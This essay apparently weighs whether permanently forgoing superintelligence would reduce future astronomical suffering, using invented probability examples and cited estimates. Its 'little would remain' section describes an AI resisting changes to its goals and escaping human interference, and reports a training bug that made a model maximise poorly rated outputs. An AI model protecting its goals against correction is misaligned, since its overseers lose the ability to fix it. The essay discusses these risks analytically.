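These agreements worked because overfishing and a thinner ozone layer hurt the people who made them. In *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith contrasts this kind of problem with the one posed by "locust-like" agents that only want to expand, and that might burn up a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Nobody can bargain with them to prevent the waste, because they like the result.

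Factory farming is also hard to end by bargaining, because farmers and their customers get what they want from it and the animals can't negotiate. Strong defences wouldn't help either, because they would protect cruel settlements as well as kind ones. Ending factory farming everywhere would take someone with power over the farmers and concern for the animals. That is a better argument for a singleton than the general danger of competition.

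Bostrom (2005) warns in *What is a Singleton?* that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad. In *Earth A Status Report*, Hanson argues that competition on the largest scale has so far been the only robust remedy for the decay of large systems. He also suspects that central rulers might not let people settle places that are hard to control. That could be an advantage for anyone worried about s-risks.

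### Is superintelligence the likeliest way to get one?

In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala* (2018), Sotala said he could not foresee very many paths to a singleton other than superintelligence. But in their paper, he and Gloor claim only that the alternatives are unlikely to happen soon, and a ban lasting centuries would leave plenty of time for them. Bostrom lists several alternatives: a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, values that every advanced culture comes to share, and a moral code whose followers favour one another so much that others have reason to join. He thinks a singleton is more likely than not to form eventually, because people have organised themselves into ever larger units, from bands of hunters to international alliances.

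Assadi points out that no state has ever ruled the whole world, and that even one lasting a million years would cover only a tiny fraction of the time Earth has left. A superintelligence might outlast any human government, and it could send copies of itself with the same goals to other stars. But several countries might build one at about the same time, and then none of them could dominate the rest.

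A world that had kept superintelligence banned everywhere for centuries would have solved a very hard coordination problem without it. People might use the same institutions to ban cruel farms. Such a ban would be feasible within the solar system, but much harder around other stars.

### Would its values be good?

Sotala and Gloor expect that aligning AI with human values would reduce s-risks, because most people don't want enormous suffering. DiGiovanni thinks alignment is neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent s-risks from AI. Most people eat meat, for instance, so a superintelligence that faithfully served their wishes might protect factory farms. Greater intelligence may not correct this, since, as Tomasik observes, many brilliant people know how farm animals suffer and eat them anyway.

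A superintelligence that cared about all suffering might still accept a great deal of it. By one of Bostrom's estimates, 10^14 potential lives are lost for every second of delay in settling space. A superintelligence that wanted to maximise happiness minus suffering might therefore use robots that suffer if designing painless ones would take longer.

A superintelligence might also give too much weight to a value other than preventing suffering. In Victorian London, some people opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause improper dreams. Sotala and Gloor warn that a small mistake in a plan for utopia could lead to far more suffering than goals completely unlike ours.

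One proposal is to give the system a simpler fallback goal in case its main goal fails a safety check. Reducing suffering might be a poor choice of fallback, because rivals could threaten to create suffering to control the system. Another proposal, from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, is to never give the system a complete description of human values, so that no error could make it pursue their exact opposite. This would make the system safer, but it would also contain less information about what it was supposed to protect.

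Building a superintelligence could increase expected suffering even if it would probably prevent astronomical suffering. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it would prevent all astronomical suffering and a 10% chance that it would cause some. Building it would reduce expected suffering only if the bad outcome involved less than ten times the amount expected without it.

### What slower progress could achieve

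People could make progress on food production without superintelligence, for example by making cultivated meat cheaper. Hunger is partly a problem of distribution. In figures that Sotala and Gloor cite from 2017, 795 million people were hungry while a third of all food went to waste.

Without superintelligence, vaccination campaigns eradicated smallpox by 1980 and rinderpest, a deadly cattle disease, by 2011. Superintelligence might bring cures for other diseases much sooner. If it did, forgoing it would mean that people who fell ill in the meantime suffered from diseases that could have been cured.

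Wild animals would be harder to help. In 1978 Swiss officials began scattering chicken heads containing rabies vaccine for foxes, and western Europe has since almost eliminated rabies in foxes. But protecting one species from one disease is far easier than reducing hunger, parasites and predation across a whole ecosystem without causing worse problems. A superintelligence might be able to predict those problems. Human scientists with better models might learn to predict them too, but nobody knows how long that would take.

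Coordination could also improve without superintelligence. Assadi suggests that AI assistants could help leaders negotiate, and that reliable lie detectors, if anyone invents them, could help leaders show how determined they are. Neither would replace a guardian with stable values in every distant settlement, and such guardians may be the most important thing relinquishment would remove.

Waiting for slower progress on Earth would add little suffering on an astronomical scale. A thousand more years of wildlife at today's numbers would amount to 10^17 vertebrate-years, about one part in 400,000 of the suffering in Earth's history.

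### Would people use the extra time well?

The opposing argument is that giving up superintelligence would let people become kinder before they gained so much power. DiGiovanni discusses a similar argument for preserving humanity's options, which is that people with time to reflect may discover moral priorities we now neglect. A superintelligence built today might lock in the values of a society that slaughters nearly 88 billion land animals a year.

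This supports a delay better than a permanent ban. After a delay, people could try to build their improved values into a superintelligence. Under a permanent ban, every settlement would have to pass those values on to each new generation by itself.

There is good evidence that concern for others has widened. Romans watched gladiators kill one another for entertainment, and medieval crowds enjoyed cruelty to animals. Most societies now reject both. Britain passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822, and the European Union banned the traditional battery cage from 2012.

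Yet the number of land animals killed for meat each year rose about sevenfold between 1970 and 2020, while the human population about doubled. The number killed per person rose from fewer than three to about nine, largely because people ate more chicken. Concern for animals grew, but demand for meat grew faster. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Sotala said he saw no consistent trend towards less suffering in the world as a whole. Better ships, for example, made the transatlantic slave trade possible.

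The farming figures show that the number of victims can grow even while people make moral progress, and s-risks depend on the number of victims. But campaigns against slavery also took a long time to succeed, so fifty years of farming figures can't show what people will do over the next thousand years.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* predicts only very limited agreement on values in the future. People everywhere want health, wealth and autonomy, but these are useful for almost any goal, so wanting them doesn't show that people share deeper values. Tomasik doubts that future people would usually do the right thing. He expects that if they discovered an immense source of computing power, most would use it to run many more minds, some of which might suffer terribly. Competition would also continue in the meantime and could make people less kind.

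### Cosmic rescue missions

The philosopher David Pearce coined the phrase "cosmic rescue missions" for sending probes to relieve the suffering of wild animals on other planets. Such missions could in principle prevent a natural s-risk. If one in 25 million of the galaxy's ten billion potentially habitable planets had wildlife like Earth's, the suffering on those 400 planets would reach the threshold for an s-risk within a billion years.

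Tomasik likes the idea of a rescue but sees several problems. Nobody has found alien life, and if it exists, most of it might be bacteria or plants. Environmentalists might want people to leave it alone, and others might refuse to pay for a rescue unless they also wanted to mine the planet. Spreading life would be easier than rescuing it, because a small capsule of microbes is simpler to send than a rescue probe, and more planets may be able to support life than already have it.

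Forgoing superintelligence would probably widen that gap. A probe that seeds microbes needs only a fairly modest AI, but a rescue probe would have to understand an unfamiliar ecosystem and manage it for millions of years with little or no help from home.

Tomasik also thinks that even a civilisation devoted to rescue would probably increase total suffering, because it could use its stars to run vastly more computation than any biosphere, and some of the resulting minds might suffer. This objection would be weaker if people banned digital minds, but they would then have fewer tools for a rescue.

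### If aliens would settle space instead

If humans don't settle space, aliens who care even less about suffering might. Tomasik gives an example in which human settlement causes 0.5 units of suffering and alien settlement causes 1. If humans don't settle space, the expected suffering is P, the probability that aliens settle it instead. Human settlement therefore causes less expected suffering only if P is greater than 0.5.

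But humane values might lose control of human settlement, through competition or a rogue AI. Let Q be the probability of this, and suppose the result would be as bad as alien settlement. The expected suffering from human settlement is then:

Q × 1 + (1 − Q) × 0.5

If Q is 0.5, human settlement is better only if P is greater than 0.75. Tomasik finds it hard to be that confident that aliens would come. Relinquishment should lower Q by removing one way to lose control. If it lowered Q to 0.2, the threshold for P would fall to 0.6.

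In another version, a rogue AI and ordinary alien settlers cause different amounts of suffering, and aliens are as likely as people to lose control to a rogue AI. If Q is 0.5 and a rogue AI causes nine times as much suffering as ordinary aliens, the threshold rises to 0.95. Both civilisations would then be so likely to end in the same disaster that it would hardly matter which one settled first.

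The result is very different if only humans give up superintelligence. If doing so kept humane values safe, human settlement would cause 0.5 units of suffering and alien settlement an average of 5, so human settlement would be better whenever P was greater than 0.1. However, settlers without superintelligence probably could not keep out aliens who had it.

All these thresholds rest on the assumptions that whoever settles a region first keeps it, that an unsettled region contains no suffering, and that people are kinder than the average alien civilisation. Tomasik thinks the last assumption is plausible because humans are much more empathetic than most animals on Earth. But he adds that human settlers might cause more of what we recognise as suffering, because they would tend to create minds like their own.

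The probability that aliens would come is just as uncertain. Riché's *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources* estimates the share of our cosmic resources that other civilizations would take if people didn't. Its conservative estimate is 64%, and its best guess is at least 84%. If suffering is proportional to resources, this share can be used in place of P. The conservative estimate is between 0.5 and 0.75, and the best guess is above 0.75.

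These estimates treat a decision made on Earth as evidence of what similar civilisations elsewhere will decide. If only the direct effects of the decision count, Riché finds the claim that others would take most of the resources mostly wrong. A related post, *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI becoming space-faring upwards*, considers the possibility that human civilisation would be hardly more valuable than the others. If human settlers caused as much suffering as alien ones, the threshold would be 1, and settling first could never reduce expected suffering.

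## How much of the risk would remain?

Superintelligence could cause astronomical suffering, prevent it, or change how much of it people cause by other means. A fair comparison has to include all three effects, so it has to weigh one whole future against another. Let B be the expected astronomical suffering if somebody builds superintelligence, and F the expected astronomical suffering if people forgo it:

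Gain from relinquishment = B − F

Residual share = F ÷ B

The residual risk, F, is the expected suffering that remains if superintelligence is relinquished. If F is 10 and the expected suffering without relinquishment, B, is 100, the residual share is 10%. Removing superintelligence from a list of dangers and adding up the rest would not give this share, because forgoing superintelligence would also change how likely and how large the other dangers are.

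The share can be greater than one, in which case the gain is negative. That would happen if a superintelligence prevented more suffering than it caused, as it might in some of the cases that Sotala and Gloor describe. It could also happen if a superintelligence killed everyone and filled space with machines that felt nothing. B would then be small, because nobody would be left to suffer. People who had forgone superintelligence would survive and might take their farms to other star systems, so relinquishment would save humanity but increase expected suffering.

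### An example with invented figures

If all the suffering in Earth's history so far counts as one unit, an s-risk begins at about a thousand units. This comparison assumes that the bad outcome in either future is 10^12 units. Digital minds that each suffered as much as an average wild vertebrate would reach that total in 400 years if there were 10^23 of them around each of a billion stars. Farms using all the energy from the same stars would take 2 million years.

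Suppose this outcome has a 1% chance if somebody builds superintelligence and a 0.01% chance if nobody does. These probabilities are invented, like the others in this example.

B = 1% × 10^12 = 10^10 units

F = 0.01% × 10^12 = 10^8 units

Residual share = 10^8 ÷ 10^10 = 1%

Relinquishment removes 99% of the expected suffering. The remaining 10^8 units are still a hundred thousand times the threshold for an s-risk, so the remaining risk can be enormous even when it is a small share of the original.

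The figure of 0.01% combines two assumptions. People without superintelligence would have to settle a great many stars, and their settlements would have to go terribly wrong. A 1% chance of each gives 0.01%. The ban might also fail at some point, and the simplest assumption is that the danger would then be the same as if somebody had built superintelligence at the start. If f is the chance that the ban fails, s the chance of interstellar settlement under a ban that holds, and c the chance that such a settlement goes wrong, then:

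F = f × B + (1 − f) × s × c × 10^12

The table keeps c at 1% and shows the residual share for different values of the other two.

| Chance of interstellar settlement | Ban never fails | 10% chance that it fails | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 11% | 51% | 90% |
| 10% | 10% | 19% | 55% | 91% |
| 50% | 50% | 55% | 75% | 95% |

If interstellar settlement is unlikely without superintelligence, the remaining risk depends almost entirely on whether the ban holds. A 10% chance that the ban fails raises the share of the risk that remains from 1% to 11%. If settlement is likely anyway, much of the risk remains even under a perfect ban.

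If the chance that settlements go wrong were 10% instead of 1%, and settlement had a 50% chance, F would be 5 × 10^10 units under a perfect ban, five times as much as B. A 50% chance that the ban failed would lower that multiple to three, because superintelligence would be the safer future under these assumptions.

On these assumptions, people gain from a ban if s × c is below 1%, that is, if they are less likely to fill the galaxy with suffering without superintelligence than with it. The chance that the ban fails changes only the size of the gain or loss.

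A superintelligence that arrived late might be less dangerous than one built today if researchers had spent centuries on safety, or more dangerous if a secret project built it in a hurry. If the delay halved the danger, a 50% chance of failure in the top row would leave about 26% of the risk instead of 51%.

### How long the ban would have to hold

A risk that looks small over a century becomes large over the time it takes to settle a galaxy. If a ban had a 1% chance of failing each century, it would have a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years and a 37% chance of lasting ten thousand. Its chance of lasting a hundred thousand years would be about 1 in 23,000. By the estimate cited earlier, slow starships would need at least 50 million years to settle the disc of the galaxy. For the ban to have an even chance of lasting that long, its risk of failure could be no more than about 1 in 720,000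 per century. If the ban had to hold in a thousand independent settlements, the risk in each would have to be a thousand times lower still.

These figures assume that the risk never changes. If it started at 10% in the first century and halved each century after that, the ban would have an 81% chance of lasting forever. The risk might fall like this if the knowledge of how to build advanced AI died out, or if building it became as unthinkable as cannibalism.

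However, more efficient training could weaken limits on computation over time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, which would prohibit training runs of more than 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. The paper cites an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling threefold each year. At that rate, a system that now takes 10^24 operations to train would take fewer than 10^22 in a little over four years, and its developer would not have to report it.

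Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress, and a completely different approach to AI might need far less computing. Scher and colleagues accept that keeping the agreement for as long as necessary "may not be practical". They envision a halt of perhaps decades, which is very short compared with the time it takes to settle the stars.

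A footnote in the Center on Long-Term Risk essay on risk factors suggests that s-risks depend on what happens once a civilisation reaches technological maturity, when every possible technology exists. If people reach that stage, superintelligence will exist too, and an earlier ban will matter only through its effect on the people who eventually built it. A permanent ban requires a civilisation that can travel between stars but never reaches technological maturity.

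### A larger share of a smaller total

Relinquishment would probably reduce total future suffering but increase the share borne by farmed and wild animals. Suppose, again with invented figures, that expected suffering with superintelligence is 10^10 units, of which animals account for 10^7, or 0.1%. Without superintelligence, the total might be 10^8 units, half of it borne by animals. Expected animal suffering would then be five times as great as with superintelligence, although the total would be 99% lower.

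The total would fall because a star can support far fewer animals than digital minds. By the figures above, digital minds using 1% of the Sun's output could suffer about 5,000 times as much in a year as animals on farms that used all of it. If biological settlers never left the solar system, and their farms used the Sun's whole output for 2.5 billion years, the suffering would come to about 1.25 million units, over a thousand times the threshold for an s-risk. Even if this were certain to happen, it would be only about 0.01% of B in the example.

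This reduction depends on a ban that also covers human-level digital minds. If emulations stayed legal, 10^23 of them around the Sun could produce about 6 billion units in the same time, and settlers could repeat that around other stars.

It is less certain that animal suffering would grow in absolute terms without superintelligence, because superintelligence might increase it too. Superintelligence could make interstellar settlement much more likely, and some settlers might want farms. Suppose it raised the chance of settlement from 1% to 50%, and that without it living things would have all the energy. Forgoing superintelligence would then reduce expected animal suffering if living things would have had more than 2% of the energy with superintelligence, and increase it if they would have had less. Yip Fai Tse's estimates of future animal numbers can't resolve this, because they don't separate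 futures with and without superintelligence.

Superintelligence could also make tyranny and war worse. *The case for suffering-focused AI governance*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that AI could intensify conflict, amplify harmful institutions and concentrate power. Scher and colleagues think that if a private company built an aligned superintelligence under present conditions, perhaps one to ten people would control it. A dictator among them would no longer depend on soldiers or successors. Forgoing superintelligence would therefore remove some of the danger from cruel people, as well as the danger from a misaligned superintelligence.

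### What people have estimated

There seem to be no published surveys or estimates of the probability of an s-risk in a future without superintelligence. The available figures are for related questions under other conditions.

Tomasik's estimate of roughly 70% is the chance that humans or post-humans who colonise space will cause more suffering than they reduce. He leaves out happiness and any bargains that people worried about suffering might strike with the settlers. He doesn't assume that anyone has forgone superintelligence, and his reasons include vast simulations run by post-humans and suffering programs inside advanced AI. The estimate also covers only whether suffering increases, not by how much, so a future with slightly more suffering than the present would count towards the 70% even though it would be far from an s-risk.

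On his website, Reducing Suffering, Tomasik gives a very similar figure, 72%, in a list of dozens of probabilities, most of which he calls quick guesses. He puts the chance that intelligence from Earth will colonise the whole galaxy at 50%. That figure doesn't assume relinquishment either, so it can't serve as the chance of settlement in the table above.

Pablo Stafforini, who wrote his own version of Tomasik's list, seems to disagree sharply. *My beliefs, updated* gives only a 10% chance that human-inspired colonisation will cause net suffering, compared with Tomasik's 72%. But much of the disagreement may be about what "net suffering" means. In an earlier version, *My beliefs*, Stafforini thought it quite unlikely that the future will contain more suffering than happiness, but 99% likely that colonisation will produce more suffering than there was before. Tomasik's definition, more suffering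 caused than prevented, is closer to the second of these claims.

Anthis's *My Answers to the Big Questions* (2021, last updated in March 2026) comes closer to forecasting a world without superintelligence. Several of its forecasts assume no AGI and no collapse of the human population. They include a 50% chance that a person will set foot on Mars by 2047 and a 55% chance that wild animal suffering will not be a mainstream moral issue by 2100. Both are relevant to s-risks, but a first visit to Mars is far short of settling the galaxy. Ruling out AGI also excludes more scenarios than ruling out superintelligence does.

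Surveys of AI risk don't show how much s-risk would remain without superintelligence. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 dangers from AI. The experts gave 18 of them a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 if business continued as usual. But a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, which is tiny compared with an s-risk. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* asked researchers which kind of existential catastrophe was most likely, assuming that AI had already caused one. That assumption is almost the opposite of relinquishment. The 2025 survey on digital minds didn't ask about a world without advanced AI either.

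For human extinction, published estimates do separate AI from other causes. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), since updated, reports a forecast from the prediction site Metaculus of a 5% chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with about 3 percentage points due to AI. It also cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about a one in six chance of extinction, with 10 percentage points due to AI. In both cases, about 40% of the risk comes from other causes. That share of the extinction risk would remain if giving up AI left the other dangers unchanged.

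The figure doesn't apply to s-risks. A pandemic could cause extinction within a year on one planet, while astronomical suffering without superintelligence requires a civilisation to survive and grow for a very long time. But a survey could divide the probability of s-risks in the same way, and it would be a more useful guide to relinquishment than any existing survey.

### The case that little would remain

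DiGiovanni considers AI a key technology for s-risks partly because an AI with definite goals would have a strong reason to keep them. It would judge any proposed change to its goals by its current goals, and would usually reject the change. The first AI that defeated its rivals and protected its goals from human interference could therefore decide what happened for an extremely long time.

Some routes to astronomical suffering require advanced AI. Training might accidentally favour AI systems that want to harm others, much as evolution produced spite in people. An error could also turn a good goal into its opposite. OpenAI once tried to train a language model to avoid outputs that people rated poorly, but a bug made the model produce as many of them as it could. The same mistake in a superintelligence meant to reduce suffering could make it create as much suffering as possible.

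If the ban also covered human-level digital minds, the remaining risk would develop slowly and depend on four steps. People would have to settle other stars, keep animals there in huge numbers, treat them badly, and continue for thousands or millions of years without being stopped. If each step had an independent 10% chance, the chance of all four would be 0.01%, the same as in the example. Treating the steps as independent probably understates the risk, because a civilisation indifferent enough to build the farms would also be more likely to keep them. If settlement and large-scale farming each had a 10% chance, but cruelty and its persistence each had a 50% chance once the farms existed, the chance of all four would be 0.25%.

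The difference in scale is harder to dispute, because a cruel civilisation with one star's worth of farms could not cause as much suffering as one with a galaxy of computers.

### The case that much would remain

In *Thoughts on AI pause*, Vinding (2024) criticises the common assumption that the future will be bad if humans lose control to AI and good if they keep it. He thinks it is unclear which would be worse for s-risks, and that preventing horrific outcomes is roughly as urgent under human control as under AI control. His reasons for pessimism include human moral failings and competitive pressure, neither of which a ban would remove. He cites Tomasik's estimate of only a 52% probability that human-controlled AGI would lead to less suffering than uncontrolled AGI.

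Vinding does not oppose a pause, but he doubts that it is among the best ways to reduce future suffering. His comparison doesn't quite fit relinquishment, because humans in control of the future might well control a superintelligence too. Relinquishment would leave the human motives that worry him but remove much of the power to act on them. His argument is therefore strongest if other technology could restore that power, such as human-level digital minds that a ban still allowed companies and governments to run.

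How much of the risk remains also depends on how much suffering superintelligence would have caused. Stafforini gives a 5% chance that human-controlled AGI would lead to less suffering than uncontrolled AGI, because he expects uncontrolled AGI to cause no suffering in most cases. If he is right, uncontrolled superintelligence adds little to B, and the residual share could easily exceed one.

Tomasik disagrees about the machines. He argues that even an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would need to do science, and that it might experiment on sentient creatures or run its factories with robots that could suffer. This dispute matters at least as much as any forecast about farms or tyrants, and it depends largely on whether useful computation tends to involve suffering, which nobody knows.

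The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* also uses the earlier argument that there are many routes to astronomical suffering and only one has to happen. But without superintelligence, nearly all of them depend on large settlements in space. Suppose there were five independent routes, each with a 20% chance of leading to disaster once people had settled the galaxy. The chance that at least one did would be 67%. If settlement itself had only a 1% chance, the overall chance would be 0.67%.

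Much of the risk would remain if a ban was narrow or likely to fail. Under a narrow ban, emulated people could both build the settlements and be the victims. Interstellar settlement might have a 50% chance of happening in that future. If the ban had an even chance of later failing, the residual share in the table would rise to 75%.

### Are the numbers too uncertain to use?

One could object that all such figures are too uncertain to guide a decision. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method even for estimating the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI. Experts' guesses range from 0% to almost 100%, according to *The Economics of p(doom)*. S-risks are even more speculative, and the residual share is more uncertain still because it divides one guess by another. If the chance of disaster in each future could be anywhere from one in a million to one in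 ten, the residual share could range from 0.00001 to 100,000.

The estimate of the remaining risk also depends on how much we trust the model. The Center on Long-Term Risk has criticised people who expect the future to contain a million times more happiness than suffering, arguing that such an extreme ratio would require enormous amounts of evidence. The claim that only 1% of the risk would remain is milder but of the same kind. Suppose someone is 90% confident in the example above, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is badly wrong and that both futures are equally dangerous, at 10^10 units each. The residual share then rises from 1% to 11%. Anyone who claims that relinquishment would remove 99% of the danger therefore has to be very sure of the reasoning.

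Ignoring very small probabilities doesn't solve the problem. Some philosophers favour this because otherwise a stranger could demand money by promising an infinite reward, and any chance that the promise was true would justify paying. But if people ignored every probability below 0.1%, they would count the 1% chance of disaster with superintelligence and ignore the 0.01% chance without it. The residual share would fall to zero, even though the risk itself hadn't changed. The answer would also depend on how they divided up the risks, since they would count a single 0.5% risk but ignore it if it were split into ten routes at 0.05% each.

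DiGiovanni discusses a broader form of the objection, called cluelessness. The probability of an s-risk may depend on so many unpredictable events that nobody can tell which actions make it less likely. One reply is that people don't have to predict the whole future if they can influence which lasting state the world enters first. A superintelligence with stable goals would create such a state, and people might be able to foresee some of its dangers.

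This reply is less helpful for judging the other side of the comparison. A ban that could fail in any century is not a lasting state, so its effects depend on everything people do while it holds. That also means people could end the ban if it proved to be a mistake, but they might never be able to replace a superintelligence that had locked in its goals.
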